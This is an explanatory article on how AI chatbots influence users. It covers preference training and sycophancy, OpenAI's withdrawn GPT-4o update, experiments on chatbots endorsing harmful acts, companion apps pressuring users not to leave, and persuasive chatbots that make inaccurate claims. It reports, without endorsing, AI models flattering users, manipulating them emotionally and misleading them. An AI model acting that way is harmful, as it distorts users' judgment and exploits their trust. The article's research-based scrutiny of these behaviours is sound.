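# Are AI Chatbots Crossing a Dangerous Line? Their Influence on Users and the Debate over Limits

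## What chatbots do and which lines they are said to cross

An AI chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. OpenAI released the best known, ChatGPT, in late 2022, and Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and many others followed. All of them run on large language models, programs that have learned from a vast amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. People use chatbots to look things up, write code and do homework, and also to talk about personal troubles such as a quarrel, a diagnosis or a bad night. Most of the criticism concerns these personal conversations. Critics say that chatbots flatter and manipulate users, draw them away from other people, feed delusions, fail people who are thinking of suicide and have sexual conversations with children. Defenders answer that many users get comfort and good advice from these conversations, and that a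 few terrible cases do not show what ordinary use is like.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A reply of two hundred words takes a few hundred steps. Nobody at the company writes or approves the reply beforehand, and the same question can get different answers.

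The probabilities come from training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage, pre-training, in which developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model. Whenever the model makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts act on one another. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model", which contains a great deal of information but has no settled manner. If it is given a message from someone afraid of losing a job, it may continue with three more such messages, as if filling out a page from a forum.

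Developers therefore train the model further, partly on examples of good answers and partly by preference training, which adjusts it towards the answers that people rate more highly. In a common version, raters see two answers to the same message and choose the better one. From many such choices the developers build a second model that gives any answer a score, r, fitted so that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

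If two answers have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to prefer either one. If answer A scores one point higher, raters should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88% of the time. The chatbot's model then produces answers, the scoring model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

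Much of a chatbot's manner comes from these ratings. The frightened employee now gets a patient, sympathetic reply with some practical suggestions, because raters like such replies. But raters generally judge an answer when they read it, without learning what the user went on to do. Under those conditions, tact and warmth score well, and agreement can too, even when the user is wrong. Researchers call the resulting tendency to agree or flatter more than the facts warrant "sycophancy."

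The public uses AI models only as part of larger systems. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components, sometimes including filters that block harmful messages. System instructions and memory matter especially for personal conversations. The system instructions are a text that the company places before the user's first message and that the user normally does not see. They can set a tone, assign a name and personality, or rule out certain subjects. A chatbot with memory saves notes from earlier conversations, such as that the user has a daughter or is getting divorced, and adds them to the text the model works from. This gives the user the experience of talking to something that knows them, although the model's weights do not change.

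The length of a conversation also affects how a chatbot replies. At each turn, the program gives the model the whole conversation up to that point, or as much of it as fits. After several hundred messages, the company's instructions are a small part of that text, and most of it is what the user and the chatbot have written. If the chatbot's earlier replies were adoring, the next one is likely to be adoring too.

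*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis, et al., 2026) examines 391,562 messages in chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Declarations of romantic interest and claims by the chatbot to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. The paper acknowledges that either such messages keep people talking or talking for longer leads to such messages. It also suggests that safeguards in these areas may weaken over many turns. The 19 people came forward because something had gone wrong, so the study cannot show how common any of this is among users at large.

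### Assistants and companions

A general assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini is meant for almost any task. Companies design or market companion chatbots to act as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Michael Robb uses a similar definition in a presentation of research by Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns for children's safety online. He includes chatbots that let people create a digital friend with chosen traits or play out scenes with characters from books, shows and games, but not homework helpers or voice assistants that just answer questions. His two main examples are Character.AI, whose users talk to invented personas, celebrities and anime figures, and Replika, whose maker sells it as a personal friend or partner that remembers past conversations. Replika's maker reported more than 40 million users in 2025, according to Moore and colleagues.

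The boundary between companion apps and general assistants is clearer in marketing than in use, because an assistant with a memory and a warm manner can serve as a companion even if it isn't sold as one. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 44% of American adults use ChatGPT and 3% use Character.AI, while 10% turn to some chatbot for emotional support or advice. Even if every Character.AI user were in that last group, most of the group would have to get their support elsewhere. Some may use Replika or a smaller companion service, but most of the 10% are probably talking to a general assistant.

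### How many people turn to chatbots for company or advice

Pew surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 49% used chatbots and 24% used them daily. One in five used them for medical advice, but only 4% said they used them for companionship. About one in five adults under 30 said they get emotional support from chatbots, roughly twice the national share (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

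*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), based on a survey three months later, classed 27% of American adults who use the internet as companion users. The survey, which the polling firm YouGov carried out for Elon University, counted anyone who passed one threshold for using AI and another for using it for emotional or social purposes. Two thirds of daily chatbot users qualified. The broader category probably accounts for most of the jump from 10% to 27%, since a person can talk to a chatbot about a difficult colleague without thinking of it as support or companionship. The samples also differed, but three months of growth can hardly explain the gap. Pew's 4% is the better estimate of how many adults knowingly use a chatbot for companionship, and the 27% is a rough estimate of how many use one for any emotional or social purpose.

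Surveys of young people vary even more. At the low end, *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot. Pew Research Center conducted the survey in autumn 2025, and 16% of the teenagers had used a chatbot for casual conversation. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) asked people aged 12 to 21 whether they had used one for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. In November 2025, 19.2% had, up from 13.1% a year earlier and almost equal to the 19.8% who had received counselling from a professional. Of those who had asked a chatbot, 63% had told nobody about it.

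Younger children also use chatbots this way. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and found that two thirds had used a chatbot. Among those who used any kind of AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or roughly 32% of all the children surveyed. Use is broadly similar outside the United States. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, of whom 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice.

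Some larger figures need careful reading. The most quoted comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, which reported in 2025 that 72% of American teenagers had tried a companion. That includes anyone who had done so once; about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. The Jed Foundation, a mental health charity, found that nearly three in five students had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely, but its 5,500 students came from schools enrolled in its own programmes. In OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), the psychologist Anne Maheux says that about as many children now seem to use chatbots for emotional support or coping as for homework. Pew's figures for teenagers, 54% for schoolwork and 12% for emotional support, do not support this, though they are from a year earlier.

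The public is uneasy about AI in general. In Pew's survey of adults, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Forty percent expected it to harm society over the next twenty years, while 16% expected it to do good. Adults under 30, who use chatbots most, were more pessimistic than older adults. About six in ten adults lacked confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly. Yet only 7% thought chatbots hurt their own relationships, while 6% thought they helped and 35% saw no effect. Children are more hopeful. In the Common Sense Media survey, 26% expected mostly good effects on their lives in the next few years, 14% expected mostly bad ones, and about half expected an equal mixture.

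### The controversy and the meanings of "a line"

The dispute became widely known in 2024, when Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user of Character.AI, died by suicide. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT too flattering. That August the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued the company over his suicide; OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused it. In November 2025 two advocacy groups filed seven more suits against OpenAI, alleging addiction, delusions and suicide. Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for minors the same month. A month later 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bereaved families had taken their claims to a San Francisco court by 1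 December, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

People mean different things when they speak of chatbots "crossing a line". Sometimes they mean that a reply breaks an ethical norm, such as telling the truth or not feigning affection. Professions have stricter norms. Moore and colleagues cite work by Iftikhar and others, who drew on practitioners' judgment to list 15 ethical risks, including "deceptive empathy", in sessions where a chatbot acted as a therapist. A reply can break an ethical norm without hurting anybody.

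A reply is dangerous if it makes harm to someone more likely, and whether it does depends on the reader as much as on the words. An accurate account of how to fast for several days breaks no obvious norm, and most people could read it safely, but it may be dangerous for a reader with an eating disorder that the chatbot cannot detect.

Whether a law has been broken varies from place to place and often depends more on the company's conduct than on any particular reply. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about products that were harmful. The states also allege that the company collected and used children's data without proper consent. If the data allegation is true, OpenAI may have broken the law even when ChatGPT gave a child only sound help with algebra.

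A chatbot's reply can break a norm of honesty without endangering the user or breaking the law. In an invented example, a woman gets home from work and asks her companion chatbot whether it missed her. It replies that it thought about her all afternoon and hates it when she is away. This is false, since the program did no thinking about her between her messages. On most views of honesty the reply breaks a norm, although some people would excuse it as part of a fiction she has chosen. The reply has put her in no danger. She knows she is talking to a program, and she smiles and rings her sister. The service told her this clearly at the start, and in most places it has probably broken no law.

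If the same words went to a 15-year-old boy who has stopped seeing his friends, they might give him one more reason to stay in his room. That danger was absent in the woman's case, and it would exist whether or not any statute covered it. If the words went to the woman again, but the company had advertised a chatbot that never pretends to have feelings, she would be as safe and content as before, but the advertisement might be unlawfully misleading.

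Each accusation therefore needs different evidence. The transcript is enough to show that the chatbot told the woman something untrue. Showing that such replies keep lonely boys at home would also require knowing how similar boys fare without them. A court ruling on the advertisement would need to see what the company promised, which is not in the conversation.

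## Excessive agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. It is easiest to see when a user is wrong about a fact, such as when someone insists that Nice is the capital of France and the chatbot agrees. Most early research on sycophancy dealt with errors of this kind, which are easy to detect because anyone can look up the answer. Agreeing with a user's delusion is a more serious form of the same fault.

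Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, describe a broader form they call social sycophancy, in which the chatbot affirms the user's actions, outlook or self-image. It can do this even while contradicting the user. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you", it rejects the stated belief but still sides with the person, and whether it should have done so can't be looked up in a reference book.

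Agreeing with a user is different from being warm. A chatbot can gently tell a man that he owes his sister an apology. It can also agree in neutral language, as in an example that Stanford University (2026) gives from the same research. A user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, and the model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". When Cheng and colleagues varied friendliness and agreement independently in an experiment, agreement had a large effect on how far participants thought themselves in the right, while a friendly tone had no significant effect.

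### How training rewards agreement

Preference training can produce sycophancy without anyone intending it. Suppose raters compare two accurate, well-written replies to a message about a quarrel. One takes the user's side, and the other points out what the user did wrong. If raters choose the agreeable reply 55 times in 100, the scoring model learns to score it about 0.2 points higher, because 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)) is about 0.55.

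Further training magnifies that small difference. In the standard method, the algorithm tries to maximise the score minus a penalty, which is a number β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. The ideal solution multiplies the original odds of one reply over another by

e^(score difference / β).

If the difference is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the factor is e², or about 7.4. A model that used to give the two replies equally often would then give the agreeable one 88% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real training stops short of the ideal solution, but the example shows how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a chatbot.

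People do seem to prefer sycophantic replies. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated them roughly 9 to 15% higher in quality than replies that disagreed with them. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals derived from user preference" in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter to *Science*. But companies also reward accuracy and safety, which can discourage sycophancy, so a lot depends on how much weight each signal gets, which OpenAI misjudged in the spring of 2025.

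### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing the update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the company's forum, a user complained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* of "absurd, unearned praise", quoting a message that called its reader "divine and chosen". By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

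The update combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the button data probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It also found that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so in general. OpenAI called this an early assessment. In its account, it reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the buttons contributed.

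None of the tests that OpenAI ran before releasing the update tracked sycophancy. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. The training had just pushed the model towards winning that sort of approval, so a more flattering model would, if anything, have passed more easily.

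OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour of this kind as a reason to block a release and to add tests for sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, a study of 106 models, notes that the documentation for the later GPT-5 describes a training reward meant to reduce sycophancy.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues sent three sets of messages to 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. The first set held 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. The second held 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict, and in each post readers had voted that the poster behaved badly. The third held 6,560 messages describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. A language model then classified whether each reply explicitly affirmed what the user had done or proposed to do.

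On average, the models cleared the Reddit posters in 51% of cases. One poster had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the most popular human reply was that people are supposed to take their rubbish home from such a park. GPT-4o praised the poster's "intention to clean up" and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

On requests for advice, the paper reports that the models' rate of affirmation was 48% above that of human advisers, though its summary says 49%. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported this as "49 percent more likely". But the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from a human rate of 39%, so the figure is probably in percentage points. The rates would then be about 87% for the models and 39% for people, a much wider gap than the article's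 wording implies.

The average endorsement rate for harmful acts was 47%, but the rates for advice and harmful acts count only replies that took a clear side. For the typical model, those were replies to 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful acts. The typical model therefore explicitly endorsed more than 600 harmful acts, about a tenth of the total.

The Reddit verdicts are also open to challenge as a standard. In his letter, quoted at length in Simanaitis (2026), *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng objects that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people treat one another in real life, where they flatter too. A friend might well have been kinder about the rubbish. Cheng and colleagues concede in their reply that any single human baseline is imperfect, since people use the same chatbot as adviser, editor and neutral outsider, but they add that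 the result held when they used judgments from paid online workers instead. The finding is therefore unlikely to be specific to one forum, but those workers were strangers too, and how friends would compare remains unknown.

Another test relies less on Reddit's verdict about who was right. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) pairs a post whose author the forum cleared with a version of the same conflict told by the other party. A chatbot that clears both narrators is siding with whoever is speaking, regardless of who was right. The study compared four models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that sycophancy differed between the ordinary chat service and the programming interface that researchers often use. Research results may therefore not reflect how sycophantic chatbots are with the public.

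The models that Cheng and colleagues tested are now old. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested 102 models, including some behind the leading chat services in September 2026, such as GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. For each of 30 decisions, such as how much of a small sum to give to a stranger, they wrote two messages in which the user leaned in opposite directions. On average across the messages, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. This tendency has shown no significant trend since 2024.

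Sycophancy appears milder in real conversations, at least with Claude. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they did not. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship problems that imitated this pressure, and Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor on relationships. Anthropic was assessing its own product and used another Claude model as the judge. It also says it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new training.

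The 9% is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's result for all 102 models, because a reply that gives three arguments for quitting a job and two against counts as slanted in their test but can still be frank enough to satisfy Anthropic's judge. Reducing sycophancy can also go too far. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 found sycophancy "markedly improved" but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which were too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

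### What agreement does to people's judgment

To test whether excessive agreement affects users, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans; their 2025 preprint had reported only two. In two of the three, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma taken from Reddit, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the poster's behaviour. One of these experiments also varied the reply's tone, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past over eight rounds with a chatbot set up either to agree or to disagree.

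The table gives the difference that agreement made, compared with disagreement, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Sense of being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, supposed author varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants were no less influenced when they believed the reply came from an AI. They also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 50% of those who had received agreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. This may be partly because the agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Yet participants trusted the agreeable chatbot 6 to 9% more, depending on the measure, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

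Cheng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy distorts judgment and that market forces alone are unlikely to correct it. One objection is that people like agreement and are entitled to it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people try unlabelled agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful. Comfort is a real benefit, and someone who calls a friend for sympathy knows what she is asking for. But many participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair". They thought they were getting an outside opinion, so their liking for it is weak evidence that they would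 knowingly have chosen flattery.

Users also want only so much agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann had people chat with an ordinary chatbot and with one instructed to be more supportive of the user's leaning. Participants rated the more supportive version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Companies may gain little by making chatbots more sycophantic than they already are, but that gives them no reason to make chatbots less sycophantic.

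A more serious objection is that Cheng and colleagues measured intentions just after a single conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned to a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. By the end, users of a sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social contacts than users of a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with other people, and their intellectual humility did not change. This is some evidence of an effect that lasts for weeks, but the effect is small and concerns satisfaction with other people more than sound judgment.

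The choice of comparison matters even more. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot, so some of the gap in their table may come from critical replies making people more contrite. Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral chatbot in a further experiment with 1,099 people, and after one conversation the sycophantic version had not increased blame of the other person or reduced participants' ability to see the other side. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral condition because people often read neutral replies as approval. If that is right, it could explain both results, but removing the flattery would then achieve little unless the chatbot also challenged people.

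Conlon and Schwardmann compared chatbot advice with no advice. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, stating which way they leaned and then, for most of them, chatting for about three minutes before choosing. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of its points supporting the user's leaning. Yet it did not entrench people's views. The gap between those who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, and answers to questions with a correct solution became more accurate. Of 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. The most likely explanation is that even slanted advice contained facts and counterarguments that people had overlooked, and that people partly discounted the flattery. With a more sycophantic version of the chatbot, the benefit almost disappeared.

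Most of these decisions concerned money, forecasts or puzzles, in which people have less pride at stake than in a quarrel with a sister. Still, in both sets of experiments, more sycophancy left people more attached to their starting point. The results conflict only if one assumes that people would otherwise have a frank adviser, and many users may have no other adviser. The evidence supports the claim that excessive agreement makes a chatbot a worse adviser than it could be, but it does not establish that people would judge their conflicts better without one. That depends partly on whom they would otherwise have asked, and chat logs contain little information about this. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of the people seeking guidance mentioned having turned to other sources of support, but it is unclear whether the rest had anyone to turn to.

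## The difference between persuasion and manipulation

Flattery mostly leaves people's views unchanged, but chatbots can also lead people to new beliefs and choices. Whether that is objectionable depends largely on how it happens. Social scientists often call any such influence persuasion. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* defines persuasion as altering someone's belief, position or opinion on a specific matter, which covers both public health campaigns and propaganda. Philosophers tend to reserve the word for changing minds with reasons or evidence that the person can weigh, and contrast it with manipulation, which bypasses a person's judgment or exploits weaknesses in it. They disagree about what exactly makes an influence manipulative, and their accounts lead to different conclusions about chatbots.

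### Three accounts of manipulation

One account treats manipulation as hidden influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a version of it in their work on online manipulation, arguing that the typical victim does not notice that anyone is steering the decision. Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, imagines a case that fits. A nurse has told the chatbot on an employer's platform about burnout, poor sleep and the cost of a divorce. The hospital then offers extra shifts at a reduced rate, and the nurse asks the chatbot whether to take them. Every sentence of the advice could be reasonable, yet the nurse cannot see whose interests shaped it. But a lot of manipulation happens in full view, as when a mother sighs to her son that she will be spending Christmas alone.

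A second account is that manipulation bypasses reason, as a subliminal advertisement would. This explains why giving someone an argument seems respectful. But the philosopher Moti Gorin objects that manipulators can use good arguments. A salesman who mentions only the true facts that favour the more expensive model engages the customer's reasoning, but many people would still call him manipulative.

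On the third account, manipulation exploits weakness. Robert Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that a manipulator tries to move away from where they ought to be. The mother's sigh is manipulative if she means it to produce more guilt than her son's absence deserves. This account explains well how open pressure can be manipulative, but it needs a standard for how much guilt, fear or trust a situation warrants, and people disagree about that.

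### Arguing someone out of a conspiracy theory

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, responding to the evidence each person had given. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the chatbot's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

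If manipulation means bypassing reason, this is a very clear case of persuasion. But the chatbot may still have exploited a weakness, because it produced evidence faster than anyone could check it. Participants had to take much of it on trust, and although that trust turned out to be deserved, they had no easy way of knowing that.

On the hidden-influence account, whether a chatbot manipulates users depends on what they know about its purpose. Suppose a government secretly arranged for a popular chatbot to raise the subject with people who doubted official accounts. Those users would not know that someone had set out to change their minds. It seems right to call the government's conduct manipulative, but it is odder to say that of the chatbot's arguments, which would be as sound as before.

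### Making a user feel guilty for leaving

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in casual conversations with six apps and, after four exchanges, send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app and judged 118 of PolyBuzz's manipulative, 114 of Talkie's, 62 of Replika's, 53 of Character.AI's and 27 of Chai's. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none.

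The study's headline figure of 37.4% is therefore 374 of 1,000 replies, excluding Flourish. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The paper's summary also uses the phrase "real farewells", although the study tested real apps without real users.

Of the 374 replies, 128 suggested that the user was leaving too soon, 79 implied that the chatbot would suffer, and 74 pressed the user for an answer. Another 58 tempted the user with a reason to stay, 50 used the language of physical restraint, and 12 ignored the goodbye. A few did more than one of these.

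De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. Each participant got one of six replies and could then leave or carry on.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages (average) | Further time (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Says it exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
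| Protests that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and forbids leaving | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Wants to say "one more thing" first | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

The begging reply kept people less than half a minute longer than the neutral one, and guilt does not seem to have been the reason. Participants' ratings of their guilt explained none of the effects, and neither did enjoyment. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", while anger helped explain why people wrote more after the other replies. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had kept writing. In about three quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that guilt may matter more after months with the same companion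 than after 15 minutes with a new one.

The hidden-influence account fits the begging reply poorly because the reply is plainly a plea, and most users of a free app can guess at the company's commercial interest behind it. The reply also doesn't simply bypass reason, since it offers a reason to stay, though a false one, that someone will be hurt. The third account fits best because the reply uses ordinary courtesy, which serves people well with one another, to keep a user who wants to go to bed from leaving.

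"One more thing" is harder to classify as manipulation. Television episodes end with similar hooks, and few viewers feel wronged. Only 4% of the participants who kept writing after it reacted negatively, compared with 33% after the grabbed arm. It was the most effective tactic, but the accounts of manipulation give the weakest grounds for condemning it.

Some of the other replies may also be harmless in context. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a user who has chosen a possessive vampire may enjoy being forbidden to leave. This defence is weaker for Replika, which is presented as a caring companion but still produced such replies in 31% of the tests. In a later experiment, people were most likely to say they would abandon the app after needy or coercive replies. This gives companies some reason to avoid such replies, although users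 who are already attached may find it harder to leave.

### Flooding a voter with claims

The largest experiments on chatbot influence concern politics. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. More than 2,000 people took part in the United States. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. That shift is small for one person but larger than political video adverts usually achieve. About a third of the effect remained after a month, according to the peer review file for *Persuading Voters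 using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025).

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. Their 76,977 British participants each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models told to persuade them, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations moved them 9.4 points on average, or 15.2 if they had disagreed at the start. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and 36% to 42% of its effect remained a month later.

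The models were most persuasive when instructed to pack the conversation with facts and evidence. This instruction produced an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Instructing the models to tailor moral appeals to the listener's values was less effective than the plain instruction. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

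Tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.4 points, which counts against the common fear that personalisation makes chatbots much more persuasive. Lachman, for example, cites studies in which personalised messages were 65% more persuasive than messages from humans or from non-personalised AI. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They also found no clear advantage for interactive conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues did find one, and their larger experiment probably deserves more weight, since a small study can easily miss a difference of three points.

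More persuasive chatbots also tended to be less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to rate 466,769 claims, and checked a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would shift people's views by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation. Of those claims, 30%, or six or seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average conversation.

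The false claims may not make chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. This is weak evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, inaccurate claims also did not add to persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A chatbot that keeps producing evidence may run out of good evidence and start using worse evidence.

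Chatbots were also less accurate when they argued for right-wing positions, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies. According to Nature Asia (2025), this happened even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

Is it manipulation when a chatbot floods users with claims? Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, though they could not see which claims were false. The flood did not bypass their reasoning, although they sometimes reasoned from bad premises. It instead exploited their limited time, since checking 22 claims at two minutes each would take about 45 minutes.

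A defender could reply that campaign leaflets are also one-sided and sometimes false, and that a voter learns more from a conversation in which four in five claims are accurate than from a thirty-second advert. That is a fair defence of the average chatbot in these experiments, but less so of one tuned to be as persuasive as possible.

A chatbot that makes only accurate claims could still be manipulative. Argyle argues in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that the democratic ideal of persuasion works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. Rand, a senior author of both large studies, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that even accurate claims can "mislead by omission". A voter who hears twenty true points in favour of a tax and none against it has been given reasons, but has little chance of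 weighing them properly.

Participants in these experiments were also paid to take part in political arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear how many people would do so voluntarily, and people may be least likely to have the conversations that persuade best.

### When voters ask for advice

Voters ask chatbots about elections on their own, and usually nobody has told the chatbot to take a side. One voter told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he no longer had time for the research he used to do, and said of the chatbot, "I actually respect its intelligence, I guess." The more immediate risk for someone like him is a wrong or incomplete answer.

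ChatGPT and Google AI failed to give complete and consistent answers to common voter questions in a test described in the States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings*. Both had improved but still connected voters with authoritative election information less than half the time.

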